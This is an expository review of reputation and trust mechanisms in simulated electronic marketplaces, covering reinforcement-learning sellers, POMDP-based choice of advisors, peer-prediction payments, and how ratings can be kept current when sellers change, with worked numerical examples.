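Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, gave their sellers delayed reward. They simulated a market in which 2,000 providers sold industrial data sets to 2,000 buyers over 120 monthly steps. Both sides used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.92, so profit a year away counted about 37% as much as immediate profit. Each provider used its accumulated profit and recent reputation to choose one of four strategies, which set the average price and quality of its data.

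The temptation to sell lower-quality data in this market is moderate. The "price-oriented" strategy offers lower quality than the "quality-oriented" one but charges more, on average 96 compared with 88. Going by the published cost formula and a 10% transaction fee, it earns about 48 per sale, compared with about 31 for the quality-oriented strategy. The quality-oriented strategy is therefore more profitable only if the price-oriented one loses more than a third of its sales.

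However, besides profit, the providers' reward included ten times the buyer's satisfaction with the purchase, plus five times any amount by which that satisfaction exceeded the provider's previous reputation. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, this bonus can reach 15 per sale, nearly the whole difference in profit between the two strategies. With this bonus, which real sellers don't receive, a provider could learn to please buyers without ever learning that pleased buyers come back.

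Yamamoto and Hayashi compared five reputation systems with a market that had none:

| Market | Main results |
|---|---|
| No reputation | Highest average quality and closest link between price and quality, but lowest total profit |
| PageRank, which ranks providers by their links to buyers | Highest total profit, lowest quality, and sales concentrated among a few providers |
| Time-decay and Bayesian-beta | Moderate, stable quality and a fairly close link between price and quality |
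| PowerTrust, which gives extra weight to trusted reviewers | Sales spread more evenly among providers |
| PeerTrust, which combines several of these ideas | Moderate, stable quality, with sales spread more evenly |

Yamamoto and Hayashi explain that quality was highest without reputation because buyers in that market based their decisions on observable quality and price. Buyers who can observe quality have little need for reputation, so this is a poor test of how reputation works when quality is hidden. After seeing these results, Yamamoto and Hayashi designed a hybrid of PeerTrust and Bayesian-beta, which linked price and quality more closely than any of the other methods.

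The buyer model is also questionable. Yamamoto and Hayashi estimated what buyers care about from the activity of 500 users of Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, treating votes for data sets as purchases. Their published formula gives price a positive weight, which, taken literally, means buyers are happier when they pay more. They acknowledge that they did not test how sensitive the results were to their settings. Since they used only one discount factor, the study can't show how much the providers' concern for the future mattered.

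### Predicting the effect of one's own reputation

An agent could also avoid some trial and error by starting with a model of how others will react to its reputation. Maoujoud and Rens (2020), in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, built an agent that estimates every agent's opinion of every other on a scale from -1 to 1. It calculates its own reputation by averaging the others' opinions of it, giving more weight to agents it rates highly, and uses the result to predict whether a partner will accept an offer. Before each action, it looks three steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.7 and chooses the action with the best predicted result.

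In one experiment, the planning agent was a buyer, A, that could make offers to a seller, B, or first do B a good deed to improve its own image. B followed a fixed schedule, refusing every offer for 20 steps, accepting every offer for the next 60 and refusing again for the last 20. Maoujoud and Rens ran the test with and without the link between A's reputation and B's predicted response. Both versions of A learned to make fewer offers when B was refusing and more when it was accepting, but the version with the link adapted noticeably faster.

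But B followed a schedule that nothing A did could change, so the experiment doesn't show that A could get B to accept by improving its reputation. The link helped because A's estimate of its own reputation was low while B was refusing and higher while B was accepting, so the estimate served as a second record of B's behavior.

A second experiment added another agent, C. For 33 steps, B refused A's offers and C accepted them. B and C swapped roles for the next 33. In both phases, A learned to prefer whichever partner was accepting its offers. In the last 33 steps, A only watched while B refused C's offers and C accepted B's. A lowered its opinion of B and raised its opinion of C, but it still preferred to trade with B. Its prediction of whether a partner would accept depended on its own reputation and its direct experience with that partner, but not on the partner's reputation. Maoujoud and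 Rens suggest adding the partner's reputation to the prediction, though this would make the model harder to design.

The same method could help a seller predict the loss from cheating before it had lost any customers. With the settings in these experiments, the seller would still cheat in the example that opened this section, because its discount factor of 0.7 is below 8/9. If ratings took much longer than three steps to appear, the seller could not predict the loss, whatever its discount factor.

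### How much the future has to count

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions under which learning agents keep cooperating. In the game closest to a market with public reputation, an agent can give another agent a benefit b at a cost c to itself. An agent that helps gets a good reputation and one that refuses gets a bad one, though other assessment rules are possible. Agents help partners with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, but they see a partner's reputation only with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good.

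An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves c. In the next round, its new partner sees its bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. Helping is therefore the better choice if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, γ only has to exceed 0.22. At γ = 0.9, the long-run value of helping is 40 and that of refusing is 36.95. The threshold is far lower than the 8/9 in the opening example because the agent here gains only 1 by refusing and risks losing 5, while the seller there gains 40 by cheating and stands to lose 5 per round. The threshold depends heavily on how much a seller can gain from one cheat compared with its normal profit.

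Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 Q-learning agents with a learning rate of 0.1 and exploration that fell from 100% to 1%. The agents initially preferred never to help, but on average over 100 runs, they learned to help partners with a good reputation. They had to learn only this half of the strategy, because the experimenters made them always refuse partners with a bad reputation. The discount factor γ was 0.999, far above the threshold of 0.22. The simulation therefore shows that very patient agents can learn to cooperate, but not that agents with a γ of 0.3 would.

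Other studies varied the discount factor γ and found large effects. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), where agents played with their neighbors on a grid, cooperation was negligible when γ was 0.7 or less. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that raising γ greatly increased cooperation in a game with reputation and a learning rate of 0.1. *Decoding trust* (2023) used a game closer to a sale, in which one player decides whether to trust the other with an investment and the other decides whether to return a share. Trust and trustworthiness became common only when γ was large and the learning rate was small.

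The evidence on learning rates is mixed. In *Emergence of cooperation*, a high rate reduced cooperation because new results overwrote what the agents had learned. But *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* found that a higher rate helped agents with many neighbors, which faced many different situations and had little experience of each. A higher rate may help a seller with few sales for a similar reason.

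Patience doesn't guarantee that agents will recover once cooperation has broken down. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studied two agents whose shared environment deteriorates when they don't cooperate. With little exploration, the agents reached cooperation from only about half of the possible starting points, and a strong initial preference for defection could trap them. Moderate exploration led them to cooperate from all but the most extreme starting points.

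But exploration works badly with permanent punishment. In Geng and colleagues' analysis of pairs of agents that meet repeatedly, a strategy that never forgives a defection needs only a γ above 0.2 with the same costs and benefits, but it becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. A strategy that returns to cooperation after both sides have defected needs a γ above 0.25, and agents learned it reliably in simulations. A permanent blacklist has a similar drawback for a seller that is still learning. If the seller explores on 1% of its sales by choosing at random between honesty and cheating, it will cheat about once in every 200 sales and permanently lose a buyer each time.

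## Choosing whom to try and whom to ask

Buyers also have to experiment, and a rating doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose a buyer has had 2 good trades out of 2 with a new seller and 80 out of 100 with an established one. The success rates are 100% and 80%, but the beta scores are 0.75 and 0.794, because two trades are too few to rule out a mediocre seller. The standard deviations of the beta distributions are about 0.19 and 0.04.

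Regan, Cohen and Poupart, in *The Advisor-POMDP* (2005), distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The established seller fails about one time in five, and collecting more data won't change that. The buyer's doubt about the new seller comes mostly from ignorance, which more trades would reduce. Under the beta distribution, there is about a 50% chance that the new seller is the better of the two, and a 27% chance that it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

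### What a trial purchase is worth

With the payoffs from Tadelis's example, a good trade earns the buyer $10 and a bad one costs it $15. The next purchase is then worth $4.85 on average from the established seller and $3.75 from the new one. A buyer that needs only one more item should choose the established seller.

A buyer with several purchases ahead can try the new seller, stay as long as it delivers, and go back to the established one after the first failure. Each success makes the new seller look better:

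| New seller's record | Beta score | Expected profit on the next purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | $3.75 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | $5.00 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.83 | $5.83 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.86 | $6.43 |

If the established seller's chance of success is fixed at 0.794, this plan loses $0.40 on average over three purchases but gains $0.38 over four. The trial is therefore worthwhile for a buyer with at least four purchases to make. If the buyer had to choose a seller for good after one trial purchase, instead of continuing to reconsider, it would need ten further purchases to break even.

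Buying from the established seller has almost no such value, since one failure would lower its score only from 0.794 to 0.786. Tran and Cohen's buyer explores at random, so it is as likely to try a seller it knows to be mediocre as a promising one it knows little about.

### Buy, ask or decline

Instead of making a trial purchase, the buyer can ask an advisor that has dealt with the seller. To compare the two options, it can use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models a series of decisions by an agent that can't see the true situation. Here, the hidden part is each seller's quality. The buyer keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible quality, and revises it after every answer or delivery. A policy specifies the best action for each belief, taking into account how the action may change later beliefs.

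Suppose the only seller is honest with probability 0.5 and otherwise never ships. The payoffs are the same as before, and declining is worth nothing. An advisor charges $1 and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the seller is honest.

If the buyer buys immediately, it loses $2.50 on average. If it asks, the advisor recommends the seller half the time. After a recommendation, the probability that the seller is honest is 0.9, and buying is worth 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 15 = $7.50. After a bad report, the probability is 0.1, and the buyer declines. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 7.50 - 1 = $2.75, which makes it the best of the three actions.

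Should the buyer get a second opinion after a good report? A second, independent advisor would agree with probability 0.82, and the belief would rise to 0.988. If the second advisor disagreed, the belief would fall back to 0.5, where asking a third advisor is worth $2.75. Altogether, the second question is worth

$$(0.81 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 15) + 0.18 \times 2.75 - 1 = 7.445,$$

or just under the $7.50 from buying at once. The buyer should stop asking, though it would continue if an answer cost less than about $0.95.

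With only one advisor available, the buyer should decline if its belief is below 0.24, ask if it is between 0.24 and 0.86, and buy without asking if it is above 0.86. The buyer should pay for information only when an answer could change its decision and the expected improvement exceeds the price, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of every seller.

### The Advisor-POMDP

Regan and colleagues proposed this approach for markets with many sellers and advisors. In their model, an advisor reports a reputation and a certainty factor for every seller. In their example, the certainty factor is the number of trades the reputation is based on.

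Their example has two sellers, each with a true success rate of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The buyer starts by treating all nine combinations as equally likely. The first advisor estimates the first seller's rate at 0.5, based on 12 trades, and the second seller's at 0.9, based on 20. In the published table, the probability that both estimates are right rises from 0.11 to only 0.42. The buyer asks another advisor, which gives similar estimates, and the probability rises to 0.79. The buyer then buys from the second seller.

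But these numbers don't follow from the formula in the paper, which treats a report as if the buyer had itself seen the advisor's trades. Eighteen successes in 20 trades are about 1,600 times as likely from a seller with a success rate of 0.9 as from one with 0.5. By that formula, the first answer should raise the probability to about 0.995, and the second question would be a waste of money. The published numbers are arguably more sensible, since an advisor that wanted to mislead the buyer could claim to have made more trades.

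Regan and colleagues ran no experiments and left modelling deceptive advisors for future work. They also noted that the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of sellers.

### A learner that values information

*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) avoids most of this computation. Its agent adds a bonus to each option, equal to the expected value of knowing exactly how good that option is. This knowledge has value only if it would change the agent's choice, either because an option that looks inferior turns out to be better than the current favourite or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

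In the opening example, the new seller's bonus is about $1.38 and the established seller's is about $0.07. With these added, the totals are $5.13 and $4.92, so the buyer tries the new seller. The bonus is only an approximation. It overstates what the buyer learns by assuming that one trial reveals the seller's exact quality, but it counts the benefit for only one later purchase.

Teacy and colleagues tested the agent in the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulated market that researchers used for competitions in 2006 and 2007. Agents appraise paintings for clients, who pay $100 each, and the more accurate agents get more clients. An agent can buy opinions from its competitors for $10 each, but their expertise varies and they may give bad answers. The agent learns a painting's true value afterwards, so it can check the opinions it bought.

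Choosing which competitors to consult is hard because the agent uses their opinions in combination. With 40 competitors, there are about a trillion possible groups, so the agent ranks competitors individually and considers only the best one, the best two, the best three and so on.

In one experiment, the market included 40 opinion providers that were not competing for profit. Only 5 were very accurate, 20 were mediocre and 15 were very poor. The agent earned more than 1.6 times as much as any finalist from either competition, including the program that had won both. A version with the same beliefs but no information bonus finished second to last among the eleven strategies, so the agent's success depended on the bonus.

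However, Teacy and colleagues had deliberately made good providers rare. In a second set of games, they varied the proportion of accurate providers. When these were as common as mediocre ones, the agent was only competitive with the previous winner. Providers also kept the same accuracy throughout, so what the agent learned about them stayed useful for the rest of the game. The testbed lets agents buy reports on one another's reliability, but this agent ignored them because they were hard to interpret.

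### Asking advisors about other advisors

The Seller and Advisor Selection (SALE) POMDP does use such reports. Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2014), in *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces*, added each advisor's honesty to the hidden state. The buyer can ask about a seller, ask one advisor about another, buy, or decline to buy. In the experiments, each question about a seller reduced the buyer's reward by 10, and each question about an advisor reduced it by 1.

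Their worked example has one seller and two advisors, each equally likely to be good or bad. A trustworthy advisor gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an adversarial one gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. In one branch of the policy, the buyer asks the first advisor about the second, then asks the second three times about the first. All four answers are favourable. The buyer then asks the first advisor about the seller, gets a good report and buys.

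By this point, the probability that the seller has high quality is only about 0.63, compared with 0.55 without the four questions about advisors. The improvement is small because two adversarial advisors endorse each other 80% of the time, almost as often as two trustworthy ones, who do so 90% of the time. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds of two trustworthy advisors over two adversarial ones by only 1.125. The answers mostly rule out the case where one advisor is trustworthy and the other is adversarial. Even the small improvement may be too optimistic, since the calculation treats the second advisor's three answers as independent, and a program that lies once may repeat the lie.

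Irissappane and colleagues tested the method in a modified version of the ART testbed, where a buyer had to decide whether each painting was high or low quality. They compared it with several other methods, including TRAVOS, which discounts an advisor's reports according to how accurate similar reports have been. In a market where most advisors were honest and the rest adversarial, TRAVOS judged every painting correctly. The SALE buyer's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, but it earned significantly more because it bought far fewer opinions at the higher price. It also earned the most when five of the nine advisors were dishonest.

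The SALE buyer still earned the most when both kinds of question cost 10, so its advantage did not depend entirely on cheap questions about advisors. But the Advisor-POMDP earned more in a test with a single purchase and adversarial advisors. It trusted one advisor picked at random, which cost little and sometimes worked better than following a dishonest majority.

The rewards in these experiments are unusual because a buyer that declines when a good seller is available loses 100, the same as if it had bought from a bad one. For most real buyers, missing a good deal is much less harmful than being cheated, so they should decline more often than this policy does.

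The method also becomes slow as the market grows. With two sellers, computing a policy took about 10 seconds for two advisors and 53 minutes for ten. *A Scalable Framework to Choose Sellers in E-Marketplaces Using POMDPs* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2016) addresses this by dividing the market into many small problems. Their extended version, *Scaling POMDPs For Selecting Sellers in E-markets* (2015), gives the details.

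Each small problem has, for example, one seller and four advisors chosen at random, and each agent appears in several problems. The division works because asking a question changes only the buyer's beliefs, not how good anyone is. For each small problem, the software calculates the best action and its expected value, which together count as a vote. The buyer first adds up the votes to decide whether to decline. If it doesn't decline, it chooses between buying and the two kinds of question, then picks a specific seller or advisor.

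With 100 agents, the full problem has 2¹⁰⁰ states and 7,941 actions. But computing the policy for a five-agent problem took 22 seconds, and the buyer could reuse it for all the others. Irissappane and colleagues measured an average value of 72 with 100 agents when each small problem had seven. The original method's best average was 65, with ten agents. More advisors therefore helped the buyer, at least in a market where 80% of them were trustworthy.

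To save time, the buyer stores a separate probability for each agent, so it loses connections such as "these two advisors are either both honest or both lying". This did little harm in tests with up to ten agents, but a market with organised groups of liars would be a harder test.

### Advisors whose reports are skewed

A dishonest advisor can still be useful if the buyer knows how it lies. Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006) used this idea in BLADE, a model presented in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*. In BLADE, the buyer compares an advisor's ratings with its own experience of the same sellers and learns how likely the advisor is to give each rating to each kind of delivery.

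In their example, the buyer knows that one seller delivers on time in nine trades out of ten. An advisor rates that seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. When the same advisor is mostly "satisfied" with a second seller, the buyer infers that the second seller usually delivers late. It doesn't need to know whether the advisor is lying or cares about something else, such as packaging. However, the buyer has seen few of the advisor's ratings for late deliveries, so its conclusion should be weaker than it would be if the advisor had also rated a seller the buyer knows is usually late.

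An advisor's consistency matters more to the buyer than its honesty. Suppose an advisor says "satisfied" after 90% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones. The buyer can reverse the advisor's answers and learn as much as from an honest advisor that is right 90% of the time. An advisor that says "satisfied" half the time, whether the delivery was late or punctual, gives the buyer no information.

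Regan and colleagues tested BLADE with 20 advisors and 22 sellers, 11 that the buyer had dealt with and 11 that it knew only from reports. They compared it with TRAVOS and with an extension of the beta reputation system that removes ratings far from the majority. As the share of deceptive advisors rose from 0 to 100%, the errors of the other two methods grew while BLADE's stayed the same. When the advisors were erratic instead, all three methods got worse by about the same amount.

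The deceptive advisors in this test always reported the opposite of what they had seen, which is the easiest kind of lie to decode. A clever advisor would tell the truth about every seller except the one bribing it. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect other advisors' reports to outweigh the false one. That is reasonable if the seller has bribed one advisor out of 20, but not if it has bribed most of them.

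BLADE also needs experience that a new buyer doesn't have. In the single-purchase tests by Irissappane and colleagues, where buyers had no experience, BLADE's accuracy was 0%.

### Private and public evidence about advisors

Zhang and Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors*, offer new buyers a substitute for experience. Their buyer calculates two scores for each advisor, both with the beta formula. The private score reflects how often the advisor's ratings have matched the buyer's own for the same seller at about the same time. The public score reflects how often the advisor has agreed with the majority of other buyers. The overall trust in the advisor is

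$$T = w\,R_{private} + (1-w)\,R_{public}.$$

The weight w is the number of ratings the buyer has been able to compare, divided by the number it needs to be confident in the private score. Once it has enough, w stays at 1 and the public score no longer matters. If the buyer accepts an error of up to ε and wants a confidence level of η, the number it needs is

$$N_{min} = -\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

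For an error of 0.2 and a confidence level of 0.8, this is about 29. In Zhang and Cohen's example, the buyer has 15 comparisons with each of three advisors, so w is 0.52. The first advisor agreed with the buyer all 15 times, the second 8 times and the third never. Their private scores are 0.94, 0.53 and 0.06. Their public scores are similar, at 0.96, 0.48 and 0.04, and the buyer's overall trust in them is 0.95, 0.51 and 0.05.

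The buyer then reduces the evidence in each advisor's reports according to this trust. If an advisor reports N good trades in one period, the buyer counts them as

$$\frac{2TN}{(1-T)N+2}.$$

This never exceeds 2T/(1 - T), however large N is. An advisor with a trust of 0.5 can so count for at most two good trades per period, even if it claims a thousand, while one with a trust of 0.95 can count for up to 38. This cap removes the problem of exaggerated experience in the Advisor-POMDP.

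In a simulated market with 90 buyers, each buyer kept a short list of the other buyers it trusted most as advisors. After 60 days, an honest buyer was on about 14 of these lists on average, compared with 0.7 for one that lied in 20% of its ratings and 0.04 for one that lied in 40%. The method detected dishonest advisors better than TRAVOS or the majority filter, whether 20% or 80% of the buyers were dishonest.

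For a newcomer, however, w is 0, so the method depends entirely on the majority. Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, shows how a majority filter can fail. If three of four advisors praise a bad seller, the combined score is 0.67, and the filter accepts the three false ratings. The public score has the same weakness. The accuracy of Zhang and Cohen's method fell sharply in the single-purchase tests by Irissappane and colleagues once three of the five advisors were adversarial.

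Zhang and Cohen also found that a buyer can consider too many sellers. In a market with 90 sellers, honest sellers earned the most when each auction admitted only 6 bidders, but dishonest sellers earned more than honest ones when each admitted 30. Competition among 30 bidders pushed prices so low that honest sellers made almost nothing per sale. A seller with a small honest profit has little to lose by cheating, as the condition for honesty in the previous section implies.

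### Learning which advisors to trust

A buyer can also learn about advisors by reinforcement, in the same way that it learns about sellers. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2012), in *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers*, give each advisor a rating a between 0 and 1, and update it with

$$a \leftarrow a + \Omega(1-a) \quad\text{or}\quad a \leftarrow a - \lambda\,\Omega(1-a),$$

depending on whether the buyer considers the latest report honest. The penalty factor λ is at least 1. The step Ω grows with the value of the transaction, so an advisor can't build up its rating with honest reports on cheap goods and then use it to lie about one expensive purchase without a larger penalty.

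The rule has some of the same weaknesses as Tran and Cohen's. In the published case, a transaction worth 1,800 gives an Ω of 0.018, and λ is 1.5. For purchases of this value, an advisor can lie in about 40% of its reports and keep its rating. Because of the term 1 - a, a lie also lowers high ratings less. It lowers a rating of 0.5 by 0.013 but a rating of 0.9 by only 0.003.

The test for honesty is also questionable. The buyer compares each report with its own rating of the seller and uses the average squared difference as the cutoff. If every advisor rated a seller 0.1 higher than the buyer did, the cutoff would be 0.01, and the buyer would call them all dishonest, even though the advisors might well be right, especially if the buyer had made few purchases. Gaur and colleagues illustrated the method with one simulated case of eight buyers, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

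Sometimes a buyer would do better to ignore its own experience. Suppose a seller's true success rate is 0.8, and advisors report on 100 trades but inflate the result by 0.1. Their report has a typical error of about 0.11, and the buyer's own estimate is less accurate than that until the buyer has made about 14 purchases. The buyer should therefore rely on the biased reports at first and on its own experience later, but it can't calculate when to switch without knowing the bias.

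Fullam and Barber (2007), in *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information*, applied reinforcement learning to the choice between experience and reputation. An agent could do this by keeping a value for each source and raising or lowering it according to the results of decisions based on that source. It would only have to learn whether following reports leads to good results, not why reports are inaccurate.

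According to Fullam's *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems* (2007), whether an agent should rely on its own experience or on reputation reports depends on how often it can gain experience, how quickly its partners change, and how accurate and expensive the reports are. Fullam also developed a way to combine the two sources and an algorithm for judging whether trust information is worth its cost. In related work with the ART testbed, Fullam and Barber found that agents that learned their strategies did better than agents with naive ones. They also point out that learning is harder when agents exchange reports, because a partner's behaviour may depend on what others have told it about the learning agent.

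### Why tell the truth?

All these methods help a buyer cope with false reports, but they don't explain why a self-interested advisor would send a true one. Writing a report takes effort, and a good tip may send other buyers to a seller with limited stock. In the ART testbed, advisors compete with the agents they advise. A seller may also pay for praise, or for complaints about a rival.

Gaur and colleagues rely partly on reciprocity. Buyers answer questions from advisors they trust, so an honest advisor can expect good advice in return. This can work in a small group whose members repeatedly need one another's help, but it works less well for an advisor that already knows the market and rarely needs to ask. Being a popular advisor is also not a reward in itself. In Zhang's simulations, advisors neither earned anything from giving advice nor paid anything to produce it.

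A platform could pay for reports, but it usually can't check whether they are true. It could instead pay a buyer when its report agrees with another buyer's report on the same seller, but this fails when most deliveries are good. Suppose 80% of sellers satisfy 90% of their buyers, and the other 20% satisfy only 40%. A buyer that receives a bad delivery should lower its opinion of the seller, but there is still a 60% chance that another buyer was satisfied, so the first buyer is more likely to be paid if it falsely reports a good delivery.

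Peer prediction solves this by paying the first buyer according to how well their report predicts the second buyer's. The platform puts the probability of a good second report at 0.85 if the first report is good and 0.60 if it is bad. It pays the first buyer $10 × (1 - error²), where the error is the difference between that probability and the second report, counted as 1 if good and 0 if bad.

| First buyer reports | Payment if the second reports good | Payment if the second reports bad |
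|---|---|---|
| Good | $9.78 | $2.78 |
| Bad | $8.40 | $6.40 |

If the second buyer is honest, a dissatisfied first buyer expects $7.60 for telling the truth and $6.98 for lying, while a satisfied first buyer expects $8.73 for telling the truth and $8.10 for lying. Honesty pays about $0.63 more in both cases, even though the platform has no information about what either seller delivered.

The main weakness is collusion. If all buyers agree to report "good" every time, each gets $9.78 per report, versus an average of $8.50 if they are all honest, and the platform pays more and learns nothing. No buyer gains by leaving the agreement, because a buyer that reports a bad delivery gets only $8.40 when the other buyer reports "good".

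Collusion can work without every buyer taking part. If the platform picks the second buyer at random and more than about 31% of buyers always report "good", a dissatisfied honest buyer also earns more by reporting "good". Random matching therefore protects only against small groups of liars.

A seller can also bribe buyers individually. With these payments, any bribe above $0.63 makes a false report worthwhile. To withstand a bribe of $5, the platform would have to multiply the payments by eight. Even if it subtracted a fixed amount from every payment so that the lowest was zero, an honest report would cost it about $46 on average, three times the price of the $15 product. The platform also has to know fairly accurately how common good sellers are and how often they fail. If its estimates are wrong, the payments may reward false reports.

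Zhang also notes that incentive schemes in general can't correct unfair ratings that already exist. A platform that starts paying for honest reports would still have to filter its old reports.

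## Keeping ratings current when sellers change

Even a truthful report can be out of date. A seller may lose a good supplier or hire better staff, and its old trades are then a poor guide to its next delivery. Sellers change in several ways:

- slow drift, in which quality moves a little at a time, as when a hotel ages;
- a sudden switch to a new level that lasts;
- regular fluctuation, as in a restaurant with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch;
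- turnover, in which sellers leave the market and new ones replace them.

The restaurant example comes from Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*. They assume that a seller's behavior, however complicated, does not depend on the rewards or penalties it receives. This excludes the harder case of sellers that alternate between honesty and cheating to exploit their scores.

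### Speed and noise

The beta score counts every trade equally, so it reacts slowly once a seller has a long record. If a seller starts failing every trade after 100 good ones, it takes 100 failures for its score to drop to 0.5. Three common methods reduce the weight of older trades.

The first is a constant learning rate (α). After a sudden switch, each purchase closes a fraction α of the remaining gap between the estimate and the new quality, so (1 - α)ⁿ of the original gap remains after n purchases. The estimate gets halfway to the new quality by the seventh purchase if α = 0.1, and by the first if α = 0.5.

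A fast estimate also picks up more noise. Suppose a seller's average quality stays the same, but single outcomes vary around it with variance σ². Each update keeps a share 1 - α of the old estimate and adds a share α of a new outcome, so in the long run the variance V of the estimate satisfies

$$V = (1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2.$$

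With α = 0.1, the estimate keeps about 5% of the variance of a single outcome. With α = 0.5, it keeps about 33%.

A sliding window averages the last n outcomes. Its variance is 1/n that of a single outcome, and it takes about n/2 purchases to move halfway to a seller's new level. A forgetting factor multiplies the weight of every old trade by a fixed fraction after each trade or each day. A factor of 0.9 per trade works almost exactly like α = 0.1. In a beta score, it also limits the total evidence to the equivalent of ten trades, so even a perfect seller can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

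| Memory | Purchases to cross halfway | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 5% |
| Window of 19 | 10 | 5% |
| Window of 50 | 25 | 2% |

The window of 19 is as noisy as α = 0.1 and takes longer to close half the gap between the old and new quality. But it closes the whole gap after 19 purchases, when the estimate with α = 0.1 still has 14% left. Vidal and Durfee's buyers used the window of 50 when they missed the improving sellers.

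For slow drift, there is a best learning rate. If quality moves up or down at random between purchases, the average squared error is smallest when

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha} = \frac{\text{variance of the drift between purchases}}{\text{variance of the noise}}.$$

An α of 0.1 suits a seller whose quality typically changes between purchases by about a tenth of the noise, and an α of 0.5 suits one whose quality changes by about 0.7 times the noise. A buyer should therefore use a higher α for sellers it visits rarely, because they have more time to change between purchases.

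### More exploration does not cure a long memory

A buyer that gives old experience as much weight as new can't make up for it by exploring more. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove this for a bandit problem whose payoffs change at most once. Their learner averages everything it has seen and explores at random with a fixed probability. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its total loss over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best current option, can be at least T/8 whatever that probability is.

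Their example has two sellers. The first is always worth 0.5, and the second is worth 0 until halfway through and 1 afterwards. Suppose the switch comes after 10,000 trades and the buyer explores 10% of the time. By then the buyer has tried the second seller about 500 times and received nothing. The second seller's average will not pass 0.5 until the buyer has made about 500 good purchases from it, which takes roughly another 10,000 trades. Exploring twice as often would not shorten the wait, because the buyer would also have recorded twice as many failures before the switch. With α fixed at 0.1, the second seller's rating passes 0.5 after seven good purchases, or about 140 trades.

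Tran and Cohen's value estimate avoids this problem because its learning rate never falls below 0.1. But a fixed memory has drawbacks too. Mendelson and Tadmor also studied sliding-window UCB, a standard method that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried within its window. A short window makes the learner keep relearning when sellers aren't changing, and a long one slows its response when they do. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for any window length, the worst-case loss grows with the length of trade, T, at least as fast as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, even with at most one change. Other methods achieve roughly √T. If trade goes on 100 times as long, the worst-case loss grows about 22-fold with sliding-window UCB and 10-fold with the other methods.

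### Forgetting needs fresh evidence

A learning rate has no effect on the rating of a seller from which the buyer never buys. If a buyer explores in 10% of auctions and picks at random among 32 eligible sellers, it tries any given seller this way about once in 320 auctions. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a rating takes seven purchases to move more than halfway to its new level, so a seller that improves while out of favor waits about 2,240 auctions. With α = 0.5, one purchase moves the rating halfway, but the seller still waits about 320 auctions for it.

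Tran and Cohen's rating is slower still, and it takes much longer to reflect a bad seller getting better than a good one getting worse. With their 2004 settings, a seller rated -0.5 that starts delivering a value of 90, which is 10 more than the buyer demands, needs 27 purchases to become reputable. That takes about 8,600 auctions if the buyer makes all of those purchases while exploring, and their simulations lasted only 5,000. A favorite rated 0.9 that drops to a value of 70 loses its reputable status after 12 purchases, which happen much sooner because the buyer already favors it.

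Some systems lower a user's rating as time passes, even if the user does nothing. *Towards dynamic interaction-based reputation models* (Melnikov, Mazzara and colleagues, 2018) multiplies a user's reputation by a forgetting factor for each idle period, then adds points for new activity. With a factor of 0.9, ten idle periods leave 35% of the old reputation. The paper compares its scores with the ranking of 15,000 users on StackOverflow, a question site for programmers. A running total of all past reputation values matched the site's ranking better than the current, fading value did. But the site ranks users by accumulated votes, so the comparison doesn't show which score better predicts who gives good answers now.

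A seller's score should become less certain during idle time, not simply lower, because idleness is not evidence of poor quality. Suppose a seller has 80 good trades and 20 bad ones, and forgetting reduces both counts to 1% of their size. Its beta score falls from 0.79 to 0.60, and the standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.24. A seller with the opposite record rises from 0.21 to 0.40 without having improved. These faded scores are reasonable only as a sign that the buyer no longer knows much and so has a reason to make a trial purchase. One model in Liu's survey instead multiplies the previous trust by about 0.85 at each step before adding random variation, so trust in an untested seller is pulled towards zero, as if the seller had cheated.

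How much should a buyer explore, then? Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, gives a usable answer for a simple market. The buyer has a current best seller, and n others are each worth g less. At some unknown time, one of the others may improve until it is worth g more than the best. The buyer knows all this, and outcomes contain no noise, so a single purchase reveals the improvement. If the buyer tries one of the others at random with probability p, its expected loss over T auctions is at most

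$$g\,p\,T + \frac{g\,n}{p}.$$

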